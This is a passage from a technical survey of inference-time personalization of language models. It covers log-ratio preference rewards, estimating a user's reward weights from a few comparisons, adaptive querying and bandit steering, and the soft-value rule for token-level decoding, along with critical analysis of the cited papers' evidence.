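A prompt can supply the user information without any training. In *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the user makes a few dozen comparisons, which the method explains using 41 predefined attributes. Each attribute is a short instruction, such as to be concise or to use proverbs. For each attribute, a small language model computes the log-probability of a response under the instruction and subtracts its log-probability under a neutral prompt. The 41 differences serve as shared reward features.

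To find the user's weights, Drift subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's on each attribute, adds up the results over all comparisons, and scales the 41 totals so that their squares sum to one. If the totals were 3 for conciseness, −4 for proverbs and zero elsewhere, the weights would be 0.6 and −0.8. The calculation takes almost no time, but it treats every attribute separately. It therefore credits overlapping attributes, such as "emotional" and "empathetic", for the same words, and those words are then counted twice in scoring. Logistic regression could correct for the overlap, but Kim and colleagues found it unstable with few examples.

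During decoding, Drift keeps the seven attributes whose weights are largest in absolute value. For each token, it runs the large model once and the small model eight times, once with each of the seven attribute instructions and once with the neutral prompt. It then divides the weighted log-ratios from the small model by β = 0.5 and adds them to the large model's scores. The two models must share a tokenizer because their scores are added token by token.

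Most of the evidence comes from Perspective, a dataset in which GPT-4 plays personas and supplies thousands of judgements for each. With 50 comparisons, Drift predicted held-out choices better than an ordinary reward model trained on 500. Kim and colleagues also tested Drift on six real users from PRISM. With up to 40 comparisons from each user, ordinary reward models did little better than chance, while Drift still predicted the users' choices. The breadth of the attributes seems to matter more than the precision of their scores, since the best five prompted attributes predicted choices better than five attributes from a purpose-built dataset of ratings.

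To test generation, Kim and colleagues used 100 comparisons per persona and had GPT-4 compare steered with unsteered responses. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Drift's responses won 63% of the time, against 54% for best-of-10 and 50% for the reward-guided decoding of Khanov and colleagues. Both alternatives relied on a reward model trained on the same 100 comparisons, so the test shows Drift's advantage when data are scarce. GPT-4 also played the personas whose labels were used to set Drift's weights, and no real user rated the steered text. Kim and colleagues claimed in the preprint that Drift significantly outperformed standard RLHF methods (training on human feedback), but in the published version they claim only performance "comparable to standard RLHF methods".

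A user who can state a preference needs no comparisons. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that takes the preference as a written instruction, or principle, such as to answer like an experienced researcher. The same model runs twice per token, once with the principle and once without, which doubles the generation time. The method starts from the log-probabilities with the principle and adds 1/β times the log-ratio of the probabilities with the principle to those without it. Relative to the model without the principle, the total weight on the log-ratio is 1 + 1/β, or 1.5 at β = 2, the setting used for personal preferences.

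On tasks that called for a role such as a poet or a business manager, a language-model judge compared principle-guided decoding with simply putting the principle in the prompt. With a seven-billion-parameter Vicuna model, the judge preferred principle-guided decoding in 56.0% of cases and the prompt alone in 7.5%. With the 33-billion-parameter version, the figures were 39.5% and 12.5%, because the larger model already followed the prompt more closely. On the smaller model, principle-guided decoding narrowly beat an earlier method that also exaggerates the principle's effect on the probabilities, by 39.5% to 35.6%. Too much exaggeration makes the results worse, and at β = 0.5 the method lost 48.8% of comparisons and won 39.0%.

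In these tests, Zhu and colleagues used a reward that sums two log-ratios, one for the current token and one for the previous one. They compared it with shorter and longer sums on general questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the longer sums, they discounted earlier tokens by a factor of 0.6. The table shows wins and losses against the same model with the principle in its prompt.

| Log-ratios in the sum | Vicuna-7B, wins / losses | Mistral-7B, wins / losses |
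|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 30.3% / 22.3% | 30.3% / 22.0% |
| Current and previous | 35.8% / 23.5% | 38.3% / 22.3% |
| Last three | 32.9% / 23.0% | 37.3% / 23.8% |
| Last four | 33.1% / 22.8% | 35.8% / 25.3% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prefix already carries the earlier information, so longer sums make the adjustment too coarse. But under the formula as they write it, two steps should give the same result as one. The previous token is already fixed when the decoder chooses the current one, so its log-ratio adds the same amount to every candidate's score and disappears when the scores are normalised. Either the software calculates something else, perhaps adding the log-ratio that each candidate had at the previous position, or the difference is noise. With 400 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so noise could account for Vicuna's gap more easily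 than for Mistral's. The ablation is therefore weak evidence for any particular number of steps.

### Ranking longer pieces of text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, also start from one written preference, but use the log-ratio to choose between pieces of text that the model has already generated. In their example, a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics and dislikes games. REAR scores a response by

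log P(response | question) + λ × log [P(response | question, preference) / P(response | question)].

Here λ corresponds to 1/β, and the default of 20 is far above the weights in the other methods. A weight of 20 on single tokens would make "bounces" almost certain in the earlier table. REAR uses it only to rank responses that the model generated with the preference in its prompt, so even the highest-scoring one is text that the model would plausibly produce. Scoring a token requires its probability with and without the preference. The probability with the preference is already available from generation, and the one without it takes one more pass over the finished response.

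Zhang and colleagues used the score in best-of-16 and in a tree search that pauses at line breaks, scores the partial responses and extends the promising ones. Their main benchmark, PrefEval, tests whether answers respect a preference mentioned earlier in the conversation. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, greedy decoding scored 67.0 on explicitly stated preferences, best-of-16 with REAR 74.1, and the tree search 77.7. Best-of-16 scored 69.0 when the same Qwen model judged the responses instead of REAR. When the conversation only implied the preference, greedy decoding scored 12.0 and the tree search 19.1. On a broader test with a separate rubric for each case, results improved only from 75.3 to 76.8. Best-of-16 took 14 times as long as greedy decoding, and the tree search took 48 times as long.

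Raising the weight λ made responses follow the user's preference more closely but answer the question less helpfully. The overall score usually peaked near λ = 20. The method uses the same λ whether a user mentions a mild dislike or states a firm requirement.

### Preference, topic, imitation or stereotype

The log-ratio equals the user's reward, up to scale and a constant, if the informed model generates text according to that user's tilted distribution. None of the four methods ensures this. Bu and colleagues argue that an adapter can change the model only a little, and that this limit acts like the KL penalty in the usual objective. The limit may keep the two models close, but it doesn't ensure that the difference between them reflects the user's preferences.

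Probability theory gives a more general reading. If both probabilities come from one consistent distribution over users and texts, Bayes' rule implies

log [P(token | prefix, information) / P(token | prefix)] = log [P(information | prefix, token) / P(information | prefix)].

The log-ratio therefore measures how strongly a token suggests that the user information is true. Suppose that describing the user as a physicist doubles the probability of "undergoes" from 0.30 to 0.60, because technical words are more common in text that involves physicists. The log-ratio is 0.69. If this physicist likes plain explanations, the score steers the model away from what they want. When the user information clearly states a preference, such as "likes plain language", the text typical of that user should mostly match the text they want, so the log-ratio is a reasonable measure of preference.

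Topic can enter the reward through the choice of the second model. Bu and colleagues got their worst results when they replaced the task model in CoPe's contrast with the original model, which had no training in writing headlines. The log-ratio then rewarded features of headlines in general along with features of this author's writing. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, raise the same problem for training pairs, because comparing a user's text with a random text mixes subject matter with style. They instead pair the user's text with a response to the same prompt from a model trained on similar users. CoPe's rejected responses also share the user's prompt. Sharing the prompt removes much of the difference in topic, but the pairs still compare human writing with machine writing, so the contrast can pick up features that all the human texts share.

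Imitation is harder to separate from preference, because both raise word-overlap scores. In one of Bu and colleagues' examples, CoPe ends a headline with "(PHOTOS)", as the real author did, while the adapter alone omits it. The tag increases the overlap, but it may be a publisher's convention and is weak evidence of what the author would enjoy reading. Imitation is useful when a user wants a draft in their own voice, but not when a user writes short emails and wants thorough explanations.

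Descriptions also bring in the model's stereotypes. Drift's attributes include "western cultures" and "eastern cultures", and their log-ratios reflect whatever the small model associates with those words. Fitting the weights to the user's choices offers some protection, since an unrelated attribute should get a weight near zero. But if the choices match one part of a stereotype, decoding applies all of it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse the biases of their prompts. A direct test would keep a user's recorded choices fixed, change only a group label in the description, and check whether the scores still predicted the choices. None of the four methods has been tested this way.

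The theory behind REAR cannot settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's reward splits into a part for the question and a part for the preference, but they define the second part as whatever is left after subtracting the first, so the same proof would apply to any added text, whether or not it expressed a preference. Their experiments are more informative. On a set of mathematics problems, greedy decoding solved 74.6%, and best-of-16 solved 82.6% with an instruction to work rigorously and check the result, but only 74.8% with an instruction to be a creative fiction writer. The gain therefore depends on the content of the added text, although working rigorously and checking the result is more a part of good mathematics than a matter of personal preference.

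A log-ratio can also miss a preference altogether. If the user information has no effect on the informed model's probabilities, they match the other model's and every score is zero. When Zhang and colleagues inserted five unrelated turns of conversation between the stated preference and the question, greedy decoding fell from 67.0 to 13.3. The tree search raised this to 33.4 by amplifying the preference's remaining influence. With 100 unrelated turns, the tree search reached only 7.2.

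The most direct test of the log-ratio is whether it predicts which of two responses a real user chooses. Of the four methods, only Drift was tested this way, with six people. Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo PRISM users' written descriptions of themselves and of what they wanted from a language model. It predicted those users' choices with about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A written description may therefore be a poor substitute for even a few recorded choices.

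## Estimating a new user's reward from a few choices

PReF and LoRe learn their reward features from many users and then hold them fixed, so a new user adds only a short list of unknown weights. The basic estimator for these weights is regularised logistic regression. For each choice, let d be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The estimate is the weight vector w that maximises

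sum over choices of log σ(w · d) − (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The first part fits the Bradley-Terry model to the recorded choices. The second pulls the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to giving each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.

Ana, from the earlier example, has true weights of 1 on plainness and 0.5 on precision. The plain answer scores 2 and 0 on these features, and the technical answer scores 0 and 2. Suppose Ana chooses the plain one, so that d = (2, −2), and let λ = 1. The best weights are then a multiple c of d, and setting the slope of the objective to zero gives c = σ(−8c), or about 0.185. The estimated weights are 0.37 and −0.37, which wrongly imply that Ana dislikes precision. Ana's choice showed only that plainness counts for more than precision, and the penalty makes the two weights equal and opposite because that keeps them smallest for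 a given difference.

The same calculation gives an approximate uncertainty. The variance of the weights is the inverse of the matrix

λI + sum over choices of p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and p is the predicted probability of the choice. The table follows the estimate through several possible histories. It includes a vague answer that scores 0 on both features, and gives the variance left as a share of the variance before any choice.

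| Ana's choices | Weights on plainness and precision | Variance left in their difference | Variance left in their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Plain over technical | 0.37, −0.37 | 45% | 100% |
| Plain over technical, twice | 0.49, −0.49 | 37% | 100% |
| Plain over technical, then mixed over vague | 0.74, 0.00 | 45% | 54% |
| Plain over technical, then technical over plain | 0, 0 | 20% | 100% |

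### Choosing what to ask

Asking Ana about the plain and technical answers again barely reduces the uncertainty and worsens the mistake about precision. Asking about the mixed and vague answers nearly halves the uncertainty about the sum of the weights and corrects most of the mistake. A pair adds little information if its responses differ only in ways that earlier choices have settled. The same is true if the outcome is predictable, because the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice but only about 0.05 when one response has a 95% chance of winning.

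Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, turn this into a criterion for planning a whole set of questions. The sum in the matrix above is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information the data give about unknown parameters. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the regularised information matrix, so a good set of questions makes this inverse small.

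The information depends on p, which depends on the weights that the questions are meant to estimate. Schacht and colleagues avoid this circularity by giving each of the K options in a question the same probability, 1/K. For a pair, p(1 − p) becomes 1/4. One version of the criterion then minimises the sum of the variances. In Ana's case, that sum starts at 2. Two questions about the plain and technical answers would reduce it to 1.20, while one question about that pair and one about the mixed and vague answers would reduce it to 0.80. Their experiments use a version that weights errors by how much they affect predicted preferences.

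Listing every possible set of questions is impossible when each option is a generated text. Schacht and colleagues instead optimise how often each of K generators uses each phrase. This makes the problem concave, so a standard algorithm finds the global optimum. For a vocabulary of about 5,000 phrases, the optimisation took ten minutes on one GPU, and the same plan can be used for every user.

Schacht and colleagues tested their planned questions on image prompts built in six steps, with GPT-4.1-mini playing a user who wanted a particular style and chose one of four images at each step. After 50 prompts, or 300 choices, the fitted weights predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% when the questions were random and 25% for guessing. The planned questions also held their accuracy better with fewer choices. But they did worse than random ones on three of the ten styles, including "forest",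 where they reached 45.0% against 67.8%. The plan is fixed before the user answers anything, so it can't adapt to the features that matter to one person. The researchers also describe a version that updates the plan between batches of answers, but these tests used the fixed one. Even the smallest test used 60 choices, far more than most people would make before getting any benefit.

### Finding one good response

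A system can answer a single request well without estimating the user's weights accurately. After Ana chooses the plain answer over the technical one and the mixed answer over the vague one, her estimated rewards are 1.48 for the plain answer, 1.11 for the mixed one and 0 for the technical one. Asking her to compare the technical and vague answers would reduce the variance of the weights more than asking her to compare the plain and mixed ones. But neither the technical nor the vague answer is likely to be the best, so a system that only has to return one good response should ask about the plain and mixed answers. Her choice between those two is less useful, though, for predicting what she would want from a different prompt.

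Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, built their method, UserAlign, for this narrower aim. It generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for one request and represents each with a pretrained embedding, a list of 64 or 512 numbers. The user's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. UserAlign keeps a set of weight vectors that are still plausible and repeats the following steps:

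1. Find the candidate with the highest reward under the best-fitting weights.
2. Search all other candidates and all plausible weights for the combination that would beat it by the most.
3. If that lead is below a threshold ε, return the first candidate. Otherwise ask the user to choose between the two and update the set.

The version with a guarantee allows for Bradley-Terry noise. It keeps every weight vector whose log-loss on the user's choices is within a margin of the lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a response whose reward is within ε of the best in the pool. With 64 features and the settings that Pădurean and colleagues chose, the margin is so large that the set would exclude nothing until the user had made more than 400 comparisons. After ten comparisons the margin is about 690, although under their assumptions no permitted weights can have a log-loss above 31 by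 then.

UserAlign therefore treats every choice as free of error. If the user chooses A over B, it discards all weights that give B the higher reward. Ana's choice of the plain answer would eliminate every user who values precision more than plainness, including Ben. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences within a short session about one task. However, the guarantee no longer applies. A Bradley-Terry user with Ana's weights would pick the technical answer 27% of the time, and UserAlign would then discard the true weights. If no weights survive, it uses the best-fitting ones, but with 20 candidates and 64 features, some weights will generally fit any set of choices that doesn't contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so most mistakes would go unnoticed.

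Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 people recruited online. Some participants followed their own taste and others played an assigned persona. At the end, each participant compared the selected response with the model's default one. The table gives the share who preferred the selected response. "Random pairs" means that the system asked about random pairs and then fitted the weights.

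| Task | Comparisons | Random candidate | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, own taste | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Food advice, persona | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Images, persona | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement came from asking users for any comparisons, rather than from how UserAlign chose the pairs. For people following their own taste, UserAlign's lead over random pairs was 9 points on food and 3 on images, with a standard error of about 5 points on each difference. On food, it had reached 79.2% after five comparisons. Its lead was larger for assigned personas, perhaps because a written persona produces more consistent answers. Participants may also have favoured a response that they had chosen several times during the comparisons. Ten comparisons is fewer than the 19 needed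 for a simple knockout among 20 candidates, but it is still a lot to ask for one piece of food advice, and UserAlign starts again with the next request.

### Learning the reward while steering

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, remove the fixed pool. Their method learns a reward from the user's choices and uses it at once to steer the text of the next two responses. The reward model is a small neural network on top of a text embedding. For each candidate token, T-POP computes

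base probability of the token + ω × reward of the prefix with the token attached.

Reward-guided decoding normally scores tokens using their log-probability, but T-POP's formula uses the probability itself. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so at the default ω = 1, a token outscores another if its reward is more than 1 higher, however improbable it is. T-POP excludes very unlikely tokens by considering only the 40 most probable ones for each of the two prefixes.

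T-POP writes the two responses side by side. The first takes the token with the highest score at every step, so it is the current best guess at what the user wants. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

ω × ν × √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g).

The vector g measures how differently the two growing texts depend on the reward model's parameters, and V accumulates the same measurement over texts already compared. The constant ν sets the amount of exploration. If the reward were a weighted sum of features, g would be the difference between the two texts' features. In Ana's example with λ = 1, after one comparison of the plain and technical answers, the square root would be 0.94 for another pair with the same difference and 2.12 for the mixed and vague answers. The second response therefore moves towards qualities the user has not yet given an opinion on, while the score keeps it reasonably good.

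The user picks one of the finished responses, the network retrains on all choices so far, and the next request starts a new round. This is a neural dueling bandit, a method that learns from comparisons while trying to show good options. Its standard guarantees cover choices among whole options, and extending them to single tokens requires a further assumption from the theory of tokenized bandits.

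GPT-4o simulated the user and chose whichever response better fitted one instruction, such as to be as concise as possible. A separate reward model scored the results. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the concise user, T-POP raised the score from 0.39 without steering to 0.56 after five rounds, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at convergence. Putting the preference in the prompt gave 0.44. Amulet, which steers tokens using a written preference, reached 0.67 without needing any choices from the user. Over three base models and four instructions, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than Amulet on average, though the two were almost level on Llama. The exploration bonus seems to help. After 20 rounds, the score was 0.64 with it, 0.57 when the second response was sampled from the steered scores at high temperature, and 0.51 when the second response came from the unsteered base model.

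Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated user's answers. With 37 of 100 answers reversed, the conciseness score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they present as robustness to noise. But with 49 reversed, which made the answers nearly random, the score was still 0.610, more than three-quarters of the gain over an untrained reward model's 0.451. With 89 reversed, the system should have learned to write at length, yet it scored 0.493, still above the untrained model. Something other than the user's answers must be raising the score, and the test doesn't identify what. Until that is known, the small loss from noise is weak evidence of how well T-POP learns a preference.

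### Evidence from other requests and other people

Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, carry evidence from one request to the next. Their system chooses among 400 written personas for the model, which it derives from the user's history, and asks for ten comparisons per request. The first response uses the persona with the highest estimated reward. For the second, the system picks the persona with the smallest value of

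(estimated reward gap)² / expected information from the comparison.

Each persona's score is the square of the amount it trails by, divided by the information it is expected to yield, and the lowest score wins. A persona that trails by 0.2 and is expected to yield 0.1 units of information scores 0.4, so it beats one that trails by 0.5 and is expected to yield 0.5 units, which scores 0.5. A new request starts with the comparison counts from similar earlier requests, scaled so that their total weight never exceeds that of one request. When a language model simulated the user's choices, the final responses beat the model's ordinary answer 83.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best alternative.

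Data from earlier users can help with a new user's first request. In Ana's example, the penalty pulled the weights towards zero. Suppose it instead pulls them towards the earlier users' average, which is 0.7 for both features. One choice of plain over technical then gives estimates of 1.07 and 0.33, close to Ana's true weights of 1 and 0.5. The sum of these estimates comes from the earlier users, because Ana's choice only gives information about the difference between her weights.

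*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) develops this idea for a service that starts with no data. Users arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions. The system answers each question in two of six teaching styles, and the user picks one answer. After each session, the method, CODuel, fits a mixture of normal distributions to the weights of all users so far, and this mixture becomes the starting assumption for the next user. The mixture keeps a broad component for users unlike any before, with at least half the probability after 20 users and at least 5% after 350. Each new choice updates the estimate within every component and shifts probability towards the components that predicted it best.

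Evidence shared across users can also mislead, so CODuel uses the mixture only while it would have predicted completed users' choices better than a learner that started from nothing for each person. In a simulated population whose users had nothing in common, the avoidable loss without this check was 13% higher than when learning each user separately. With the check, the two losses were about equal.

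Puech and colleagues measure loss by how far both displayed answers fall short of the user's best one, so uninformative or unpleasant questions count against the method. They subtract the loss that is unavoidable because the system must show two different styles. On three sets of simulated students not used in development, CODuel reduced loss by 48%, 44% and 46% compared with showing random pairs. Without evidence from other users, the reductions were 30%, 27% and 28%. The best fixed weights for each student, chosen with hindsight, would have reduced loss by 81% to 85%.

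How the method shares evidence matters a great deal. HierTS, an earlier method that learns only the average user, removed 23% of the loss on the first set, less than learning each student separately did. In development, a single normal distribution did as well as the mixture if the method also learned how people vary around the average. So the service needs to know which features people differ on, but it doesn't have to sort them into types. Language models played all the students. To check the simulated choices, two of the authors judged 204 comparisons for the described students. The model agreed with each author on about 73% of the comparisons, and the authors agreed with each other on 69.6%.

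### One person, several preferences

Pooling a user's choices assumes that they all come from one reward. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, give examples of people whose stylistic choices reverse between prompts. One user chose numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. Another preferred a detailed summary of one personal story and a short summary of another. A third liked a clarifying question in reply to a request for a poem, but not in a discussion about eating meat. (The paper seems to have swapped the names of the two datasets in these examples.)

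Two opposite choices are weak evidence that a user's preference changes between prompts. A user with a steady 70% chance of choosing the more concise response will give opposite answers to two such questions 42% of the time, and the responses also differ in content. Even if the preference does change, the user may still have a stable reward, because a reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt. The same person can consistently want steps for recipes and prose for advice. A feature such as "conciseness" can't capture this kind of change if it has one weight for every prompt. A feature for "format suited to the task" could explain both choices with a single weight, if the feature network learned it.

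EXACT keeps a separate description for each past prompt instead. For every recorded choice, it searches a list of 42 attributes, such as "formal" or "vivid", for the three that most increase

log P(chosen response | prompt, attributes) − log P(rejected response | prompt, attributes).

EXACT chooses attributes one at a time. In a test, this reached 90% to 97% of the value found by trying every combination. When a new prompt arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's three attributes to the model's instructions. For users who had compared summaries, this method predicted 65.1% of held-out choices with a Llama model, compared with 57.4% when using one set of attributes for all of a user's prompts. The gaps with two other base models were 6.5 and 8.8 points.

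The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because the single set was the highest-scoring one in the training data rather than a set of weights fitted to all the user's choices. Drift, which does fit such weights, scored 58.7% with the same Llama model. Each result also comes from three samples of only ten users.

Yu and colleagues support retrieval with a theorem about a user whose prompts fall into separate topics. It shows that averaging over all topics leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and that averaging within the right topic avoids this error. But the theorem is about averages of prompt embeddings, and EXACT copies the attributes from a single past choice. Suppose a user's true weight on conciseness is 1 for work and −1 for personal matters, and each choice gives an estimate with variance 4. Pooling ten choices from each topic gives an expected squared error of 1 + 4/20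 = 1.2. Averaging only the ten from the right topic gives 0.4, but using the single nearest choice gives 4. For one user in the study, all ten test prompts retrieved one of two past choices, so an accidental click on either would have affected about half of the new responses.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scoring rather than the prompt. Its reward model is a language model that reads the user's past choices and current request, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, derives weighted criteria from that description and scores each response. It can therefore score responses for brevity when a user is driving and for expressiveness when the same user is in casual conversation. Training rewards the model for picking the response the user chose and for covering preferences the user had stated.

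The eight-billion-parameter version predicted 72.7% of choices in a set of Chatbot Arena users and 65.3% in PRISM. A pooled reward model predicted 67.2% in the Chatbot Arena set and 63.3% in PRISM. In a separate test with OpenAI's o3, without further training, situation-specific descriptions gave 69.1% and 63.9%, and a fixed description of each user gave 67.7% and 58.5%. The fixed descriptions came from a different method, so the gap may partly reflect how each method writes and applies its criteria.

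One written description can be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also generate several and average the resulting scores. They add scores based on the histories of similar users, whom they find by grouping descriptions into 50 clusters (user prototypes).

| Scores from the user's own history | Scores from similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
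| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Including eight similar users improved predictions about as much as adding 16 descriptions of the user, but including 16 similar users made predictions worse than no averaging. This is partly because the formula adds the average of the user's own scores to the average of the other users' scores, so the others always have half the influence. Including more of them doesn't change that share, but it brings in people who resemble the user less. The share also stays at half as the user's own history grows, whereas in CODuel other people's influence fades with each choice. The method has to write out an assessment before it can give a score, so it suits selecting among finished responses much better than steering every token.

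### Noise, inconsistency and change

Random mistakes shrink the estimated reward gap without reversing it. Ana chooses the plain answer over the technical one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If she accidentally clicks the wrong answer one time in ten, the observed rate falls to 68% and the estimated gap to 0.78. This weakens the steering as much as a 29% increase in β would. Collecting more choices brings the estimate closer to 0.78, but not to 1. Accidents do more harm to a method that treats answers as certain, because a single one can eliminate the right weights for the rest of the session.

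Preferences that depend on the situation do more harm, because the estimator can mistake them for indifference. Suppose Ana prefers plain answers about health and technical ones about work, but the features don't distinguish the two topics. After she chooses one plain answer and one technical answer, both estimated weights are zero. Only 20% of the variance in their difference remains, compared with 37% if she had chosen the plain answer twice. The calculation treats the contradiction as good evidence that Ana hardly cares, because a choice carries the most information when the model considers both options equally likely. Further choices would strengthen that conclusion, and an uncertainty bonus would steer later questions away from the contrast that matters, between plain and technical answers.

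When taste changes, old choices outweigh new ones. If a user makes 20 choices with Ana's 73% rate for plain answers and then comes to prefer technical ones just as strongly, the expected overall rate for plain answers is still 58% after ten more choices. The system therefore keeps steering toward plain answers, and the rate takes another ten choices to fall to 50%. Discounting each older choice by a further 10% would speed up the correction, but even a long history would then carry only the weight of about ten choices. T-POP trains on the full history with equal weights, and Qu and colleagues leave long-term change to future work. Puech and colleagues assume fixed preferences within a session and offer no guarantee if those preferences drift. EXACT can preserve an outdated taste because, when a prompt occurs more than once, it keeps the attributes with the highest score rather than the most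 recent ones.

Repeating a question could help separate these cases. Accidental clicks produce mixed answers even within a few minutes. A preference tied to the situation should give the same answer whenever that situation recurs, and a change of taste should show up only after a longer interval. However, a criterion based on information about fixed weights gives repeated questions low priority, because fixed weights mean that the user's reward doesn't change.

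## How a preference over whole responses fixes the next token

A user's reward applies only to complete responses, but a decoder has to choose one token at a time. The tilted distribution gives every complete response a probability, and these probabilities determine how likely each token should be to come next. The decoder therefore needs no further judgements from the user.

### The exact rule

To find the probability of a token after a given prefix, add up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with the prefix and that token, then divide by the total for all responses that begin with the prefix. Apart from the constant Z(x), which cancels, each total is the base model's probability of the opening multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's ways of finishing it. That average equals exp(V/β), where V is the soft value of the opening, so

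tilted(token | prefix) = base(token | prefix) × exp([V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)]/β).

V(prefix) is the same for every candidate token, so a decoder can ignore it and normalise the results. This leaves V(prefix + token)/β as the exact token score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule without the logarithm, multiplying each token's base probability by the average of exp(reward/β).

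For a complete response, V is simply the reward. For anything shorter, it follows from the soft values one token further on:

V(prefix) = β log [sum over tokens of base(token | prefix) × exp(V(prefix + token)/β)].

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of choosing actions for later reward, call this a soft Bellman equation. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) derive it from the chain rule of probability and establish a one-to-one correspondence between models that produce text token by token and models that score whole sequences. A preference about the whole response, such as whether the ending answers the opening question, can therefore be expressed exactly in next-token form.

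The formula is this simple because adding a given token to a prefix can produce only one new prefix. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to replace the step-by-step recursion with a single average over complete continuations. This replacement wouldn't work in a dice game, because the average over rolls would sit outside the logarithm.

In one example, β = 1 and the base model starts a response with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the reward is 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. After B, the reward is always 1.

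| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.05 | 4 | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| A, poor ending | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.30 |

The first two rows give A a total of 0.70. Soft values give the same answer one token at a time: the value is log(0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9), or about 1.85, for A and 1 for B, and e^1.85/(e^1.85 + e^1) is 0.70. The user may find A and B equally good as openings, but the right token score is a forecast of how the response could end. The rule of Khanov and colleagues instead rates the words written so far.

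Exact token scores would greatly reduce the sampling needed. Rohatgi and colleagues compare two ways of drawing from the tilted distribution, both of which generate candidates and reject some of them. When the candidates are whole responses, the running time grows with the largest factor by which tilting raises the probability of any response. With single tokens and exact scores, it grows with the largest such factor for any one token, multiplied by the response length. If tilting doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 positions, the first method needs about 2^100 responses, while the second needs a few hundred tokens.

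The soft value is usually intractable to compute exactly, and estimating it from a small sample is unreliable. Ten sampled continuations of A would all end poorly 35% of the time, giving an estimate of 0 instead of 1.85. Practical decoders therefore rely on learned estimates, whose errors can build up over a long response. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the base model's top few candidates, as does the rule of Khanov and colleagues.

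### Why the average reward is the wrong forecast

Scoring a token by the average reward of the base model's continuations can give the wrong probability. In the example, the averages are 0.4 after A and 1 after B, so A would get a probability of 0.35, half the correct figure.

The average is the expected reward if the base model finishes the response unaided. But the decoder keeps steering, so after A it reaches the good ending 86% of the time instead of 10%. The steered continuation has an expected reward of 3.43 and a KL divergence of 1.58 from the base model, and the difference is the soft value, 1.85. Zhou and colleagues explain that a soft value is always the maximum, over all decoders, of the expected reward from that point minus the penalty for leaving the base model. On the full objective, expected reward minus β times the divergence, the unsteered base model scores 0.70, a decoder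 that uses average rewards scores 1.26, and the exact decoder scores 1.51.

The two kinds of score disagree more as steering gets stronger.

| β | Soft value of A | Probability of A from soft values | Probability of A from average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the soft value lies between the average reward and the highest available reward. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. The better token can therefore change with β, as it does here just below β = 2. This means a service that lets users adjust the steering strength can't just rescale one set of token scores.

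Zhou and colleagues use a similar tree to show a flaw in two earlier methods, Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling, which both score by average reward. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets 0, for an average of 0.05. As β approaches zero, a decoder that scores by average reward always goes left and gets 0.1, while the exact decoder goes right and gets 1.

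They add that average rewards can also take the decoder further from the base model. In their calculation, the divergence approaches log(1/p) for both decoders, where p is the base probability of the branch that the decoder chooses. This omits the log 20, or about 3.0, that the exact decoder adds by also picking the rare good ending on the right. Average rewards therefore cause the larger divergence only if the base model takes the left branch less than a twentieth as often as the right one.

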